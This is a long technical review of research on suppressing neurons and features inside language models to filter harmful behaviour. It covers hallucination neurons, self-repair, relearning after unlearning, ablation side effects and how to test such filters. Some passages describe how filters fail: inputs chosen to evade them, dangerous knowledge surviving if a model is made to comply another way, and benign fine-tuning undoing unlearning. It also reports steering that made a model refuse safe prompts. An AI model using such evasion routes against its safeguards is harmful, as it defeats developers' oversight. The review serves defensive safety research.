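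Research on toxicity provides more direct evidence. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One explanation for why this makes a model less toxic was that it dampens a small set of toxic neurons. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured these neurons' contribution by copying activations between the versions of a model from before and after training. The dampened neurons accounted for less than half of the reduction in toxicity, measured along the direction of a toxicity probe. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across most neurons, some of which reduced toxicity while others promoted its opposite.

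This finding shows how one kind of training reduced toxicity, which may differ from what a filter could achieve. Training can adjust every weight a little, so its changes need not be concentrated in a few neurons. A filter could change the outputs of a few toxic neurons much more. Still, the finding fits AURA's result in MPT-7B, where scaling many neurons slightly worked better than zeroing a few.

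Safe behavior may be somewhat more concentrated. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, cite a 2024 study in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behavior. But 5% of the neurons in a model like Mistral-7B is about 23,000, and the study found that the safety neurons overlapped significantly with the neurons for helpfulness.

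### The search for hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) makes the most optimistic recent claim, that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 can be used to predict whether a language model is about to hallucinate. Other researchers have since tested this claim, and their results show that the answer can depend heavily on what an experiment measures.

Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every neuron, they measured what share of the MLP layer's output came from it while the model was writing the answer:

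contribution = |aⱼ| · ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖MLP output‖

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is its write vector, and the double bars mean length. They then trained a linear classifier to recognize wrong answers from these contributions, using an L1 penalty on the sum of the classifier's absolute weights, which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-neurons. There were about 160 in Mistral-7B and about ten in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 458,752 neurons in each.

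On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They usually also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. But Llama 3.1 8B's classifier was right only 43% of the time on questions about invented things, which is worse than guessing.

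To test whether the neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They mainly measured over-compliance rather than the rate of false answers. Over-compliance is their term for accepting a false premise, believing misleading text in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when challenged, and following harmful instructions. All four behaviors generally increased with the factor, though not always steadily. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, as the plotted percentages suggest, zeroing the neurons reduced over-compliance by only two or three points. The researchers conclude that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

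*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026) repeated the search in five models and six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 in the area they were trained on and 0.56 in the other areas, which is not far above chance. Some did worse than chance outside their own area. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so the activity that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers to moral questions.

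Vaddi and Vaddi then zeroed the H-neurons in three of the models and counted wrong answers on 200 questions per area. The error rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is about seven answers in 3,600 and well within chance variation. Tripling the activations also changed almost nothing. They conclude that the neurons are reliable markers of hallucination but too few to control it.

Cavus and colleagues published a more detailed check in September 2026, using Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Detection worked well on biomedical questions, where eight of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma were enough for an AUROC of 0.97, but on questions from web searches the AUROC was only 0.63.

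Zeroing the H-neurons also had a statistically significant effect, but it lowered accuracy, which should have stayed the same or risen if these neurons caused hallucinations. Zeroing nine H-neurons in Gemma reduced its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with hallucination. In the medical model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% when H-neurons were zeroed, but rose to 50.4% when random neurons were.

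The main finding is that the selected neurons aren't special. Of 22 H-neurons across three sets of questions in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier hadn't selected. The L1 penalty explains why the classifier left out these correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two share it equally, so small accidents in the data determine which neuron gets it. A penalty on squared weights would favor the equal split, because it would fall from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When Cavus and colleagues switched to that penalty, at most a quarter of the H-neurons were still among the top-ranked neurons. Repeating the original method on resampled trivia data also changed the selection. The average overlap they report is equivalent to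 two sets of ten neurons having about six in common.

### What the experiments measured

These seemingly conflicting results could all hold, because the three groups measured different outcomes. Suppose the H-neurons mainly affect how readily a model gives the answer a user seems to want. Zeroing them would then make it reply "I don't know" more often. Say the model normally gets 50 of 100 trivia questions right and 50 wrong. If zeroing makes it decline five questions it would have got wrong and two it would have got right, false answers fall from 50 to 45, but accuracy also falls, from 50% to 48%.

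This would look like success on Gao and colleagues' tests, which reward a model for rejecting a false premise. It would look like slight damage on Cavus and colleagues' test if they scored it with the rule they used to find the neurons, which counts a refusal as incorrect. It would barely show up in Vaddi and Vaddi's results. In five of their six areas, the model had to choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw, so it had little opportunity to admit ignorance.

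This explanation fits the pattern but is only a hypothesis. Cavus and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether zeroing the neurons damaged the model's general abilities. Such damage could also explain the small drop in accuracy. A better experiment would use the same neurons and the same open questions throughout, and count correct, false and declined answers separately.

If the hypothesis is right, the neurons affect how the model decides to respond rather than the knowledge behind the answer. Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal suggests something similar, since removing one direction was enough to stop chat models from refusing. A few units may therefore strongly influence whether a model goes along with a request, while the facts it would use to answer remain spread over many others. Filtering those few units would be useful against sycophancy but much less useful for removing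 dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge would still be there if an attacker got the model to comply in some other way.

Near-copies also make suppression harder. A detector needs only one neuron from a correlated group, because each carries almost the same information. But a filter that zeroes that neuron leaves the rest of the group active, and later layers can still use the signal from them without any adjustment.

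## Does the network make up for what is removed?

Near-copies of a filtered neuron carry the same signal whether or not the filter is running. Other parts of the network change their output when the neuron is silenced, which can offset some of the loss. Researchers call this response self-repair.

The unit's direct effect is what it adds to the score of a chosen next token if nothing else in the network changes. For a neuron with activation a and write vector w, this is

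direct effect = a (w · t) / S

where t is the list of weights that turns the final state into that token's score, and S is the number by which the last normalisation step divides the state. Researchers then ablate the unit, let all the later layers react, and see how far the score really drops:

self-repair = direct effect − drop

Suppose a unit contributes 2.0 to the score of "Austin". If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.8, the rest of the network has repaired 1.2, or 60% of the loss. The result can also be negative. If the score falls by 2.5, the self-repair is −0.5, because the ablation has also disrupted later components that relied on the unit. (All this assumes that the replacement value adds nothing to the score, which is roughly true of a value from an unrelated text.)

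### Whole layers and single heads

For *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers, the answer's score fell by less than the layer's direct effect on it. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

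In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether networks also compensate for a less drastic change than removing a whole layer. They removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B as it processed a million tokens of ordinary text from its training data, then repeated the test on other model families. The network partly repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the same head, the repair could be close to nothing or more than the head's entire contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to how much repair will occur on any particular prompt.

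### Where the missing 1.2 comes from

Another head may act as a backup, contributing nothing to the score while the original unit is active and 1.2 when that unit is silent. Removing the unit then takes 2.0 from the score, but the backup adds 1.2, so the score falls by 0.8.

Cancellation gives the same result without any other unit switching on. Suppose a later neuron normally responds to the unit's 2.0 by subtracting 1.2, so that the two together add only 0.8. Ablating the unit removes both contributions, so the total falls by 0.8 rather than 2.0. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP layer of several models. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different prompts tended to involve different neurons, so the compensation can't be prevented by also filtering a few fixed neurons.

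Layer normalisation also makes up for part of what is removed. It divides the final state by a number proportional to the state's length, and removing a unit usually makes the state shorter. Suppose the unit contributes 2.0 to a score and everything else contributes 13. If the divisor shrinks enough to raise the remaining contributions by 2%, they add up to 13.26, and the score falls by 1.74 instead of 2.0. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they describe the figure as a rough indication. How often the divisor shrinks depends on the replacement value. For one head, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every token they checked, and resample ablation reduced it on 91%.

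Changing a unit's output gradually can distinguish a backup from cancellation, which removing the unit completely can't. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak and then switch on, while a cancelling neuron should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with true and false statements in four chat models, where one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They moved these neurons step by step towards the values they take for the opposite verdict and measured the contributions of 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 pushed against the main neurons. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. They conclude that the apparent repair is opposition that already existed before the change.

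That conclusion may be too general to draw from one task, particularly since the later units were chosen for write vectors that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. If it holds for harmful functions, though, mild filters have no special advantage. Halving a neuron's signal would also halve the opposition to it, so the network would cancel the same fraction of a mild edit as of a strong one.

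### Repair without dropout

Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training technique that silences random units so that the network learns not to depend on any particular one. The researchers who first noticed backup heads in GPT-2 Small suggested dropout as an explanation, but in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. They conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate.

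Rushing and Nanda lean towards another explanation, in which each layer reduces whatever error remains in a running guess at the next token. If an early head fails to copy a name into the answer, a later head that can copy names will reduce the resulting error. The "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small support this explanation, because they also copy names in other texts when nothing has been removed. However, the network doesn't seem to make up for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, and this is evidence against the explanation.

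Cancellation is common in undamaged networks too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous one's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. In OLMo 7B, the pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through training. It was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, whose designs include dropout, so dropout is not its cause. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a layer adds several candidate meanings and the next one, with more context, removes the wrong ones. If something like this is right, self-repair is mostly a side effect of how these models normally work.

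### A small effect does not clear a unit

Suppose unit A adds 1 to a harmful answer's score, and unit B adds 1 only when A is silent. Ablating A alone doesn't change the score, because B adds the 1 instead, and ablating B alone has no effect because B was already inactive. A developer who tests units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both would lower the score by 1.

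GPT-2 Small largely makes up for the loss of three attention heads when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". These heads help to copy "Mary" into the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects.

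Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are removed. This identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. When they removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The search therefore depends on already knowing the main components, and finding those is usually the hard part for harmful functions. Self-repair may be one reason zeroing the hallucination neurons changed error rates so little.

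### Filtering whole groups

A natural way to limit compensation is to filter the backups too. A filter that covers several layers, or every unit linked to a function, leaves fewer parts to compensate. The floor on the Assistant Axis fits this, since it had too little effect at one layer but worked across eight or more.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives further support from models that answer questions about pictures, in cases where the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any single head would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The benefit of filtering a group instead of a single head thus depends on the model. Grouping also seems relevant to sycophancy, where *Gotta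 Catch them all* (2026) reports three heads that can substitute for one another.

Repair continues when larger groups of heads are removed. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ablating ten heads of GPT-2 XL triggered repair that restored 0.97 points of the answer's score, 0.51 of which came from other components contributing more. With twenty or more heads removed, these increased contributions were at least twice as large as the gain from weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's score. Twenty is still a small fraction of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. Removing many more might leave too little of the network to compensate, and would be more likely to break something else.

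Which units are removed matters, as well as how many. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with random disturbances of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed.

### Retraining can bring a function back

All of this happens within a single forward pass, with fixed weights. With further training, the model can also relearn the function. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took small language models that label names in text, ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, and zeroed the top half. They then retrained the models on the labelling task. The F1 score below combines the share of names found with the share of labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

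| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.937 | 0.434 |
| After zeroing | 0.034 | 0.385 |
| After two rounds of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| After eight rounds | 0.928 | 0.507 |

In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that responded most to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to something similar before. One that used to respond to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

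The DistilBERT result is striking, but it was an easy test of relearning because the retraining data taught exactly what the researchers had removed. The DistilGPT2 result is even weaker evidence. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered the model's score to 0.219, far more than zeroing the neurons ranked as important did, so the ranking is unlikely to have isolated what the model needed.

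Later work suggests that removed material can return even when the new training data doesn't contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased single concepts and then trained on unrelated ones. The erased concepts could return, and the weights moved almost straight back along the path of the erasure. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless text restored forgotten answers when the text had the same sentence structure as the removed material, even if it was about different people or things. Text on the same topic in a different format did not restore them. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on harmless questions and answers could therefore undo the filter by accident.

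How easily knowledge returns depends on the method used to remove it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the material they had unlearned. Knowledge suppressed with RMU came back more sharply under ordinary weight updates than under updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports much stronger resistance for its own method, JensUn. A model retrained on two of five removed topics answered only 5% of questions on the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Gradient masking also resisted relearning well in tests by Shilov and colleagues.

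*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed the 10% of neurons with the largest weights from two ResNet classifiers. Accuracy fell to chance and stayed there through 20 rounds of retraining. These neurons were evidently essential for recognizing anything at all, so removing them is not a good model for a selective filter.

A filter that runs as a hook is separate from the weights, so retraining can't erase it. But it acts on fixed neurons or directions, so if retraining has moved the function elsewhere, the hook will keep suppressing units that no longer perform it. Developers would have to identify the relevant units again after each round of training.

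### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A language model also has another way to recover, because the text it has already written is part of its input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects and strengthened an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one case they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and strengthened a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

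Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of the 4,877 its last attempt was better than its first. Four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures exclude answers that returned to the subject without an explicit restart.

Off-topic words alone can prompt a restart, without the model detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched test. It is harder to explain why, under continued steering, text that followed a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, while text that followed an equally long on-topic opening scored 30.4. The wording of the correction may simply be a stronger cue, or internal features may help.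 Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas zeroing random features didn't lower it.

The prompt had a much larger effect. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. More generally, people can choose inputs that avoid the activations a filter monitors or weaken its effect, so a filter that works on ordinary requests may still fail against someone trying to defeat it.

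It is still unclear whether models recover in the same way from a safety filter. McKenzie and colleagues added irrelevant topics, which leave obvious traces in the text. Suppressing a harmful feature may leave nothing that looks like a mistake, and the model would then be less likely to start again. But if a filter made the model skip a step in a set of instructions, the gap would be visible, and the model might fill it a few sentences later.

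## What else changes when units are suppressed?

Even when a filter overcomes the network's compensation, it can do harm, because suppressing a unit may change answers unrelated to the target. The damage can show up as a lower exam score, or in a subject that nobody thought to test.

### Units that harmless tasks also use

The simplest cause of side effects is that the suppressed unit also does something useful. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an attempt to measure this in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, and added each feature's direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a steering factor that ranged from −20 to 20. They then gave the model two knowledge tests, along with the BBQ questions about social stereotypes and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

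Steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on the knowledge scores for any of the 29 features, but the scores fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a factor of 12, the model completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with text about women in elementary teaching.

Steering also had side effects within the tolerable range. Raising the gender feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9 points. As in the tests on neurons, the labels were poor predictors of what steering would change. The broadest features did best, and one for multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds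 of bias in BBQ without lowering BBQ accuracy.

Some of this spillover may come from the model's associations between opinions rather than from the features. Durmus also reports that when the researchers set the model's view of abortion using only a prompt, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time if the prompt generally favored abortion rights and 51.45% of the time if the prompt generally opposed them. If the model links the two opinions that closely, a more precise feature might not separate them either.

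In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini by steering SAE features also made the model refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the lower scores came from worse answers.

Knowledge with both good and bad uses is a harder problem, and better features can't solve it. Nerve agents and some pesticides block the same enzyme. A doctor treating a poisoned farm worker needs to know this, and so might someone planning an attack. A filter that removes the fact keeps it from both of them. They differ in their intentions, which aren't part of the chemistry. A conditional filter can treat them differently if their messages reveal those intentions, but not if both send the same question, because the network then receives the same input. Removal makes more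 sense for details that have almost no harmless use.

### Values that later layers have never met

Suppressing a unit can cause damage even when the information it carries is useless. Suppose a unit's output stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on all text, with a mean of 5, and later layers depend on a value near 5. Replacing the output with its mean changes it by at most 0.1. Replacing it with 0 gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, and the resulting damage makes the unit look essential. This happened with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, where setting them to zero ruined the model but setting them to their means did not harm it.

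Zeroing an irrelevant unit can also impair a relevant one, because both use the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is considered more aggressive than mean ablation. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero instead of to their mean values.

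Li and Janson use a small example to separate lost information from misleading information. A classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and relies on one unit to tell them apart. Without that unit's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5. The resulting loss of ln 2, about 0.69, measures how much the unit's information matters. If the classifier instead receives the unit's value from the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the resulting infinite loss overstates the information's importance.

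They then compared replacement values in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer separately and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The reference method replaced each unit's value with its value from the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and changes little else. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the units agrees with the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

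| Replacement | Average loss from ablating a unit | Agreement with the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Zero ablation makes the average unit look 17 times as important as optimal ablation does. For the median unit, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent importance came from using zero as the replacement value. The ranking of units by importance also changes, which matters to a developer who uses ablation to choose what to suppress. But Li and Janson fitted the optimal constants to this one kind of sentence, so the low loss doesn't show that the same constants would be safe on other text.

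The choice between means and zeros seems to matter less for single neurons. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B (the numbers each attention head produces just before its output projection). Next-token accuracy fell from 60.05% to 49.71% with means and 48.03% with zeros. Most of these neurons have values centered on zero, so the two replacements are often nearly the same. Using each neuron's most common value did slightly better, at 51.30%. Values taken from random or machine-generated text reduced accuracy to between 17.93% and 27.01%, probably because half the neurons then carried signals from an unrelated input.

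*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, for MLP neurons, circuits looked about equally necessary under zero and mean ablation. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zeroing in reward models, which score answers during training. A developer therefore has to test the replacement value on the specific model.

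### Strong reactions in the wrong direction

A neuron may react strongly to a subject and still push the answer in the direction the developer wants. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, encountered this when they looked for neurons behind demographic bias. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as whether a job applicant was Christian or Muslim, and scored each neuron by

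score = average over all pairs of | mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2 |

The absolute value discards the sign. Suppose two neurons each average 2 on the prompts about Muslims and 0 on the prompts about Christians. The first neuron's write vector makes a hostile continuation more likely, and the second's makes it less likely. Both score 2, but zeroing the first reduces bias and zeroing the second increases it. The formula also gives a high score to a neuron that reacts in opposite directions on different pairs.

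Martra and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring neurons for religion and tested the models on BBQ. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person is guessing. Others include the answer. In the table, a positive score means the model leans towards the stereotype, and a negative score means it leans the other way.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Religious bias, answer not stated | Religious bias, answer stated |
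|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on the questions without a stated answer, but zeroing 40 made both scores worse than before. In the larger model, zeroing five neurons slightly increased bias, while zeroing 20 greatly reduced it. The scores have no margins of error, so the smaller changes may be noise. The swing from 3.84% to −1.67% is less likely to be noise, but it reversed the bias instead of removing it.

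The same filter could also improve some written answers and make others worse. Martra and colleagues zeroed the five neurons with the highest scores for race in the 1B model. In a prompt about a police officer approaching a Black man, the filtered model had the officer demand to search the man instead of threatening to shoot him. But in a prompt about a Latino family moving in, the filtered model's answer included neighbors who "started to hate them", and the original model's did not.

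The highest-scoring neuron for religion scored 32% above the next one, yet zeroing it alone barely changed overall bias. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the network compensating. A simpler possibility is that the neuron reacts strongly but has little influence on the answer. Measuring its direct effect would help to decide between the two explanations.

The proposed remedy is a signed score, and earlier work supports the idea. In BERT, an older language model, researchers used integrated gradients to select neurons that pushed towards a stereotyped answer. They found one to three neurons per stereotype, and zeroing them consistently lowered the model's confidence in the stereotyped answer.

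Fairness Pruning hardly changed scores on five general benchmarks, with the 1B model keeping 99.49% of its performance on average. The paper presents this small loss as the result of zeroing at most 40 neurons, but the researchers ran these benchmarks only after zeroing five or 20. Zeroing 40 neurons increased religious bias, and its effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

### Effects that do not add up

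Developers often measure the effect of suppressing each neuron alone, then suppress many together. The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects only if later layers respond to each neuron independently. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are activations that both equal 1, so its output is 1. Zeroing either activation lowers the output to 0, and so does zeroing both. The joint effect is therefore 1, although the separate effects sum to 2.

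*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every combination of twelve neurons in three small language models on questions that take two steps to answer. On average, a combination's effect was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had effects that clearly differed from that sum, so most of the shortfall probably comes from many small interactions, some too small to distinguish from rounding error.

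Removing a group of heads that share a job can also have a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone, as happened with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small and their backups. When Gong and colleagues removed a random set of the same number of heads, the separate effects roughly added up to the combined effect. Adding separate effects therefore failed most clearly for heads that work together, which are the kind of units a filter would target.

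Tests that remove one neuron at a time can miss damage to harmless abilities for the same reason. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons that helps a model handle "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of the six barely changed the model's predictions, but removing several could disrupt them badly.

Measuring pairs might seem to solve this, but it didn't in *Perturbation Probing* (2026). For neurons i and j, its interaction term is

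I = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating i − effect of ablating j

In Llama 3.2 3B, the sum of these terms over 184 pairs correlated at only 0.20 with the error left by the single-neuron effects. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ subsets. It is more practical to test the finished filter as a whole and retest it whenever someone adds a neuron.

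### What it costs to run

Adding a fixed vector takes very little time. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compared three steering methods in a model that controls a robot, where one call took about 127 milliseconds without steering. The methods' typical times were within 1.2 milliseconds of one another, even though one of them multiplies the activations by a matrix. Most of the added time was the fixed overhead of calling a PyTorch hook.

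An SAE adds more computation, but the total overhead can still be small. In *Dr. No* (2026), a conditional SAE filter in a model that reads images raised the time for ten multiple-choice questions from 839 to 847 milliseconds, a 1% increase that was smaller than the variation between runs. Memory use rose from 14.8 to 15.3 GiB. Multiple-choice answers are short, so this is weak evidence about the overhead for a 1,000-token answer, where the SAE has to run for every token.

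The computing time per token depends on how much of the SAE the filter needs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that encoding and decoding every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding a vector. If the filter always changes the same features by the same amounts, a program can combine those changes into one vector beforehand and skip the SAE. Clamping requires the current strength of each clamped feature, but in an SAE with an ordinary ReLU encoder, computing each strength takes only one row of the encoder. A filter that monitors ten features and clamps another needs 11 rows, even if the dictionary has 16,000 features.

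Methods that adapt to the text take longer to run, and when the delay occurs depends on the method. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes one that recomputes its change for every token, which slows down the whole answer, whereas fixed vectors add almost no delay. The method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) ranks the model's layers before the model writes the first token, so the delay is proportionally largest for short answers. A plain on-off condition need not save or add much time, because servers process many users' requests together, and the simplest program computes the change for all of them and multiplies it by 0 where the detector hasn't fired.

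### Tests for a claimed filter

A filter's effect should be larger than the effect of suppressing the same number of random units from the same layers. This comparison needs more than one random set. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used five in its test of neurons for grammar, but if the chosen neurons were no different from random ones, they would still have the largest effect of the six sets one time in six. With 19 random sets, that chance falls to one in 20.

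Developers should also test the filter on subjects that they didn't use to build it, especially those closely related to the harmful one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, changing neurons shifted the model's preference by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on the questions used to select those neurons, enough to reverse the answer, but by only 0.09 to 0.18 times on other two-step questions. Tests should also include harmful requests worded unlike those in the filter's training data, since it should still work on them.

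Tests of general ability can detect damage only if the model already does well on them. Salamandra-2B, another model in the Fairness Pruning experiments, scored 25.1% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Even a very harmful filter could not lower that score much, so Martra and colleagues rightly treated the benchmark as unreliable for this model. A test for over-refusal needs harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how doctors treat nerve agent poisoning. Someone also has to check the answers, because the model may reply to every question but less accurately than before.

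Long conversations need a separate test. Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of derailing the model at each token, independently of the others. A one-token multiple-choice answer will almost never reveal the problem, but over 1,000 tokens the chance of at least one derailment is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The test should also return to earlier topics after many turns, because the filtered model's own words become part of its input.

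Finally, tests of a filter should mainly measure the harmful behavior itself. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that removing some neurons increased the correct answer's average lead over a wrong one but lowered accuracy. This can happen if a few large gains outweigh several losses. If the lead on four questions changes from 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 8, 1, −1 and −1, the average rises from 1 to 1.75, but the model now gets half of them wrong. Similarly, a filter could lower a model's average preference for harmful answers while making some of them more likely. For a filter against weapons advice, experts would have to grade complete answers, including answers to people trying to get around the filter.
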